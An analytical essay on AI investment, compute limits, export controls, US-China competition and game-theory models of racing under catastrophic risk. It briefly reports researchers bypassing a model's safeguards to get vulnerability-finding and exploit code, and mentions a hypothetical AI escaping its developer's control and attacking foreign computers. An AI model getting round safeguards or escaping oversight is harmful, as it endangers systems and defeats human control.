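Investors pay for expected revenue as well as revenue already earned. In mid-2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, after telling investors that its annualised revenue would soon pass $50 billion, up from $4 billion in July 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). It went public in November. Two days before the shares began trading, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The offering raised $81 billion, the most in history, and by 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price.

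Landymore says the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors probably wouldn't pay that for the present business alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as getting AI to improve AI, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails to do it. On that reading, people who bought the shares were partly betting on the feedback loop whose strength economists can't yet establish.

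OpenAI has found capital harder to raise. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

### From capital to compute

Most of the hardware belongs to four companies, which use some of it themselves and rent out the rest. Their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The last column of the table shows free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. A Chinese broker calculated these figures, which appear in 智通财经's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026).

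| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Plan for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | −$25 billion |

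Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total. The research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine American and Chinese companies to rise from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

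Compute will grow more slowly than those dollar figures. TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but the number shipped to rise by only 36%, so the average price would go up by about 40%. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines, and part reflects shortages, especially of memory chips. When Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, its chief executive said the main reason was more expensive memory (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*), so much of the extra $20 billion bought no extra compute.

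The last link, using compute to build better models, takes most of an AI company's computing budget. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers.

### What one year's spending has to earn

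To estimate how much revenue the investment needs, suppose that $550 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026, about three-quarters of the total, is for AI, and that the equipment lasts five years.

1. The equipment loses 550/5 = $110 billion of its value each year.
2. The money still tied up falls from $550 billion to zero over the five years, so it averages $275 billion. A 10% return on that is $27.5 billion a year.
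3. The companies therefore need about $137 billion a year in gross profit before depreciation.
4. If 60% of revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, they need 137.5/0.6, or about $230 billion a year in revenue.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $229 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $351 billion |
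| Equipment lasts six years | $199 billion |
| Investors require a 15% return | $252 billion |
| Margin is 40% | $344 billion |
| Margin is 70% | $196 billion |
| Only $450 billion of the outlay is for AI | $188 billion |

The revenue needed depends mostly on the margin and how long the equipment lasts. The required return matters much less, because most of the cost is replacing hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it assumes will last six years. It assumes seven to forty years for data centres. But a chip can still work after six years and earn very little. Rental prices used to fall by about 30% a year as better chips arrived. At that rate, a chip in its fifth year earns 24% of its first-year rent, and the 2026 equipment would have to bring in about $410 billion in its first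 year to earn the same total over five years.

Each year's spending also adds to the revenue required. If the companies spent the same amount every year, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use at once, which would require about $1.15 trillion of revenue a year.

For comparison, the combined cloud revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was $110 billion in the third quarter, up 56% from a year earlier. That increase of $39 billion a quarter comes to $157 billion a year, about two-thirds of what the 2026 outlay requires. Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. But the figure leaves out the extra advertising that Google and Meta sell by using AI, and much of the equipment they paid for in 2026 isn't running yet. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would count much of it twice, because they pay it to the cloud companies as rent.

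The investment could therefore pay off, but only if revenue keeps growing by roughly $200 billion a year, or by more if spending rises to $1 trillion.

### Why the investment might falter

The four companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, with plenty left over. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion for 2024 and $11.2 billion for 2025, and over the latest twelve months it was minus $42.4 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies' operating cash flow rose by 10% on a year earlier, while their cash spending on equipment doubled. They can sustain this trend only with outside funding.

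Lenders and new shareholders are increasingly funding AI investment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent 121% of its operating cash flow on capital projects in the third quarter and sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta is putting up a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Debt and leases let companies build sooner, but commit them to payments even if customers leave.

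AI companies have taken on the same kind of risk. By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion over two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

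Trouble at one AI company could quickly spread to others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft report about $1.8 trillion of future business under contract, but some of it comes from AI companies, which makes it weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone is about $121 billion, more than a fifth of that service's order book. Those orders depend on Anthropic continuing to grow. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue broke on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Shares in Nvidia, the leading chip designer, fell 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing for its chief executive probably contributed.

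OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. According to Forlini's source, OpenAI has $130 billion, enough for about three years at that rate. It can survive 2027 without another funding round, but needs one to keep expanding as fast as its rivals.

Businesses will stop paying for AI if they don't eventually benefit from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had not risen from 37%. A useful technology can take a while to raise profits because firms need time to reorganise around it, but investors may not wait that long.

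Some of them have already lowered their expectations. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who suggested that spending on data centres up to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. This is one investor's remark, made a month after TrendForce had raised its forecast. Over four years, Link's lower figure works out to $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is close to what TrendForce's nine companies are spending now, so spending would stop growing but would not collapse.

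### Why it might continue

The best argument against a bubble is that few AI chips are idle. CoreWeave's chief executive says the company is "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and raised prices by 20% when contracts came up for renewal. Amazon's chief executive said in the summer that even $220 billion would not build enough capacity to meet the year's demand. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late.

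Prices for old chips are even better evidence. CoreWeave's prices for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, which date from 2020 and 2022, rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. If companies had overbuilt, the oldest chips should be the first to lose value. Todd had noticed rental prices starting to rise in the spring, after years of decline, and suggested that hardware becomes worth more as the AI systems it runs do more valuable work. If these prices last, five years is a cautious estimate of the equipment's life.

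The cloud companies are also making money from renting out their computing equipment. Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and the cloud business's operating income tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That income is calculated after depreciation, but only on equipment already in use, and on the assumption that servers last six years.

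Data centres are full at today's prices, but some of the demand comes from AI companies spending their investors' money. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which helped to fill data centres and drove up the price. If investors stopped funding AI companies, part of the shortage would disappear. But Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, was 15% in the third quarter, so its demand for compute doesn't depend entirely on investors' money.

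AI spending looks unlikely to fall in 2027, since the companies have signed contracts and customers are waiting. The risk grows after that because the spending plans rely on revenue continuing to multiply. A company that has borrowed to prepare for a fourfold rise in revenue can get into serious trouble if revenue only doubles.

### Training compute and its physical limits

Money can't buy compute that nobody is able to build or power. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a single training run could become by the end of the decade. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. The study estimated the biggest run that each constraint would allow:

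| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030, in calculations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs could physically keep growing fourfold a year to 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Power was the tightest limit, but it still allowed a run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The estimates were very uncertain, particularly for data, because it was unclear how much images, video and AI-generated text could add to the supply of human writing.

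Spending has more than met that condition, but not in the way the study described. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, fourfold growth a year would have taken the largest training run past 10²⁷ by late 2026. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶. Other companies may have used more, and most no longer publish the figure. Still, Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and it reached the frontier with runs at least 2,000 times smaller than the tightest limit in the table. AI companies now also need a great deal of compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the total supply of compute limits them more than the size of a single run.

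That supply is short. The 2024 study identified high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as one of the main bottlenecks in chip production, and memory is now pushing up the price of servers. The chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, lists power, permits and skilled labour as the limits on turning spending into working compute. Running out of data has been less of a problem than many people feared, thanks to better filtering, artificial examples and reinforcement learning.

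These shortages slow the growth of compute, but they also make a crash less likely in the near term because they keep companies from building far ahead of demand. A crash could still come later if many delayed projects open together in 2028 or 2029, just as demand weakens.

### What a crash would do to capability growth

Earlier investment booms ruined many investors, but the infrastructure they had paid for survived. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the railway network roughly tripled to about 6,000 miles as companies finished lines they had already begun. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt after 2000, but internet traffic kept growing quickly, and later businesses used the fibre at a fraction of its original cost.

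AI chips would also remain usable if their owners went bankrupt, but a server has perhaps six useful years, whereas railways and fibre last for decades. The four companies' third-quarter spending in 2026 equalled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so much of their AI hardware is new and would keep working into the early 2030s. A crash would make it cheaper to rent, which would help universities, start-ups and any AI company that still had cash. A slump that outlasted this hardware would be far more damaging, because too little new hardware would replace it.

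In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and AI funding stayed scarce for years. The systems of that time were expensive to maintain and useful for only a few tasks, so they brought in little revenue to keep the work going. Today's leading AI companies bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, which makes an equally severe drop in funding unlikely.

The figures used earlier for the feedback loop give a rough estimate of how much a crash would slow progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, and that a tenfold gain in either adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compute then contributes about 9 points a year and software about 7, for a total of 16, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured. If a crash froze training compute but did not affect software progress,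 scores would rise about 7 points a year, a little under half the former pace.

The true effect could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new methods. A company short of money might also cut research before it cut the service its customers pay for, and research takes most of Anthropic's computing budget. But the effect could be smaller if AI systems take over enough of the research, or if losing customers frees up chips for experiments. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of Anthropic's recent gains, which also suggests the company could keep improving its models for a while with the compute it has.

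Only a severe crash would stop the total amount of AI compute from growing. If spending stopped rising, companies would still add about as much hardware each year as they did in 2026, and more if memory became cheaper. The strongest firms could also keep investing if others failed. Google has a profitable advertising business, and governments might support AI companies they consider strategically important.

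A five-year crisis that halved the pace of progress would delay AI capabilities by about two and a half years. The delay would give people working on protection valuable time, but it would make little difference to whether dangerous systems arrive before 2100.

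## How governments compete over AI

The argument's second claim also depends on rivalry between states. Governments put much less money into AI than companies do, at least in the United States. They influence its growth more through permits, trade rules and decisions about what to regulate.

### The United States

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, declaring that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the plan assumes that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits for decades. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power (Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*,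 2025).

The plan made 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had published a finished result for seven and partly implemented 54. Work continued on another nine, and the public record did not show what had happened to the other 33.

Most of this activity makes it easier for companies to build. Agencies have opened a faster permit process to data centres and chosen federal land for them. The Department of Energy has offered about $1.9 billion to improve power lines, roughly what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects each day in 2026. The Wilson Center found no completed data centre or extra megawatt that it could attribute to the plan.

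The administration has also tried to limit regulation. A December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge, and the Department of Justice created a task force solely to fight such laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. At a summit in India in February 2026, the U.S. delegation also rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

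Military use is growing too. In May 2026, the Department of War agreed with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### China and the European Union

China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" programme, aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 and set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without having the world's most capable model.

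China's push to develop its chip industry is a separate, more defensive effort. In 2024, China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The fund covers the whole chip industry, not just AI. In October 2025, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies in its proposals for the next five-year plan.

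The European Union is trying to avoid depending on either country. In April 2025 it proposed up to five AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That is roughly what Meta spends on capital projects in three months. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

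### How the chip controls work

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting the compute they need to develop and run frontier models for military or civilian use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

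The controls don't cover every useful chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chinese companies can also get around the controls by getting chips through other countries. For example, a buyer in Malaysia could import chips legally and then pass them on. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers whose headquarters are in the United States.

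The same rule covers a simpler method, in which the chips stay in Malaysia and a Chinese company rents them over the internet. Sellers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting work between sites. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

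BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At typical efficiency, 760 H200s would need about two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent chips for ordinary business but makes large training runs on them impractically slow.

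BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule also formally abolished most of a Biden-era regulation from January 2025, including its controls on exporting the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had never enforced that regulation.

### The order against two Anthropic models

Five months before it abolished the controls on model weights, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a different way. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

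| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national, even Anthropic's own staff; Anthropic cannot check nationality, so it turns both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
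| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |

Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

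If that is right, the order protected very little. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government did not publish its order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders have heard the technical case mainly from Anthropic.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners worldwide. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

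To get US restrictions on its advanced models lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the option to reimpose the restrictions. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

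The episode suggests that rivalry can restrict access to AI as well as speed up its development. Worry about foreign rivals led Washington to take a leading model away from everyone within hours, including Americans. But the order did nothing to stop Anthropic from developing its next model, and it gave other governments a reason to build models of their own. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

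### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The leading Chinese AI systems are probably three to eight months behind the leading American ones, depending on how researchers measure the gap. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figure, which is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

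| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on ECI | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
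| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | about 3 months |

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, even by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. Headlines can exaggerate as well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models, but Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship a month earlier. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

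If the leaders speed up, a follower can remain four months behind while the gap in capability grows. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the older pace of 14 points a year, four months would have corresponded to fewer than 5 points.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap the chip controls explain. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests that the controls have some effect, but they have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Without the controls, the gap might have closed completely, or it might be much the same because Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and learned from American models. Bessent has pointed out that China ordered few H200s, and thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. The low orders could mean that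 Chinese companies have enough compute, or that Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips even if those chips are worse.

The chip controls probably limit the quality of a Chinese company's best model less than they limit the total amount of work the company can do. A company can concentrate its chips on one strong model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. If AI research becomes largely automated, a chip shortage would matter more, because a company's chip supply would limit how many automated researchers it could run.

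### Whether it is a race

Those who call this a race can point to what officials say and do. The US plan uses the word repeatedly, and in June the director of the CIA compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's armed forces openly plan for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets and make decisions. A government that expects AI to decide future wars has a strong reason to avoid falling behind its rivals.

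Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first and that Chinese policy aims mainly at economic use. On this view, talk of a race is dangerous because it helps create one. American officials cite China as a reason to relax regulation and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials then conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, and spend more on their own technology. American officials can point to that spending as proof that they were right.

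This has happened before. In the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many American politicians believed it was far behind. The supposed "missile gap" helped justify a large build-up.

The targets in AI Plus are about adoption, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of Chinese policy. The chip programme fits the feedback story less well. China founded its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so the controls may have strengthened the drive for self-reliance but did not start it. Chinese companies can have bigger ambitions than the state. DeepSeek says its goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said the company was aiming for superintelligence.

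The two countries clearly compete over chips, markets and military uses, but the public evidence that their governments are racing to build superintelligence is much weaker for China. Whether governments are racing matters little to AI progress in the next few years, because companies have their own reasons to continue, but it greatly affects the chance of an agreement. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would give up little by accepting limits on the most dangerous systems, whereas one that believed the first superintelligence would decide the balance of power would be much harder to persuade.

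### Voluntary promises and bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) In the voluntary accord, the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

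The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. Four weeks is also very little time to hire an auditor and agree on what it may see. Still, the administration spent the previous year trying to remove rules, and it is now considering whether to make these binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

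Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block individual models but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

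None of the three had become law by early December. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated before then.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). But at the September meeting Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

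When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this is a broader commitment. It is also harder to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it without thinking.

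If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation through the warning channel might prevent retaliation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

None of these agreements slows AI development. The new chip rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments seem willing to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings as long as doing so doesn't weaken their competitive position.

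### Secret programmes and private motives

Public documents show little of what governments would most want to hide. The United States keeps its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and a group of policy organisations wrote to the president in September to ask for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't see what the armed forces do with AI on classified networks. China publishes even less, and its official defence budget doesn't show how much it spends on AI.

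The lack of a published Chinese plan for superintelligence is only weak evidence that no such plan exists. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Training a frontier model would be harder to hide in one respect, because it would need a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a military model or running an ordinary commercial service.

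Motives are even harder to establish. American officials who talk about a race may believe in it or may want Congress to approve more money, and Chinese officials who talk about cooperation may be worried about AI or may hope to slow down the country in the lead. How governments act when safety conflicts with gaining an advantage is better evidence than what their officials say. So far, neither government has publicly given up a significant advantage in AI for the sake of safety.

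## Models and experiments on racing under shared risk

A disaster would hurt the companies and governments that caused it, so it isn't obvious why rivalry should make them take more risk. Economists have built models of this problem, and a few researchers have had people play it as a game for money. In all the models, competitors can rationally take risks that leave every one of them worse off. The results differ on whether more competitors or more openness makes this worse. Most of the numbers in the models are assumed, so they are more useful for showing what racing depends on than for measuring how dangerous the present race is.

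### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but if only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one is fast and 10% if both are. A disaster costs each firm 300, whoever caused it. A firm's expected payoff is:

chance of winning × 100 − chance of disaster × 300

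| A firm's own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 − 6 = 44 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Fast | 80 − 18 = 62 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

A firm gains 18 by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose speed and get 20 each, although each would get 44 if both were careful.

Speed raises a firm's expected winnings by 30 and the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points. A firm therefore gains from speed if a disaster would cause it a loss of less than 750, since 4% of 750 is 30. Above 750, each firm prefers to be careful even if its rival is fast. Somewhat below 750, both firms race even though each expects a net loss. With a loss of 600, two fast firms each expect 50 − 60 = −10, but a firm that slowed down alone would expect 20 − 36 = −16.

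A firm's decision depends only on the risk that its own speed adds. If some outside danger added 20 percentage points of risk to every cell of the table, neither firm would change its choice. Harm to everyone else doesn't affect its decision either. If a disaster would do a million units of harm to the rest of the world, each firm would cause 40,000 units of expected harm to outsiders by speeding up, for an extra gain of 30.

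Beliefs about risk matter as much as incentives. A firm that thinks its speed adds 1 percentage point of risk, rather than 4, will race unless its loss from a catastrophe would exceed 3,000. If the loss is 1,000, this firm races while a rival that believes the figure is 4 points is careful, and the racing firm wins 80% of the time.

### Enmity, extra teams and information

Real developers can choose many levels of caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams that each have a skill level and choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's *s*.

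Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams can see one another's skill, and the best team leads the next best by Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value to the second team of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of:

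s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution.

Extra teams raise the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. The table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

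| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Information about rivals' progress raises the risk here because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The leader then has to cut its own safety in response. A leader that knows it is far ahead has less need to do this, but narrow leads are more common.

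These percentages depend on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If skill ranged from 0 to 2, the figure for two fully informed teams would fall from 67% to about 42%.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

In the two-firm example, a big enough loss stops the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, argues that this can fail however large the disaster is. The players have to decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and each fears that the other will deploy first. In simplified form, if V is the value of being first, S the value of being second, p the chance of ruin and D its cost to each player, the payoffs are:

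being first = V − pD

being second = S − pD

The difference between them is V − S, so D has no effect on the choice. The same thing happens in the two-firm example if a firm's own speed adds nothing to the risk, because then no loss, however large, would make it slow down.

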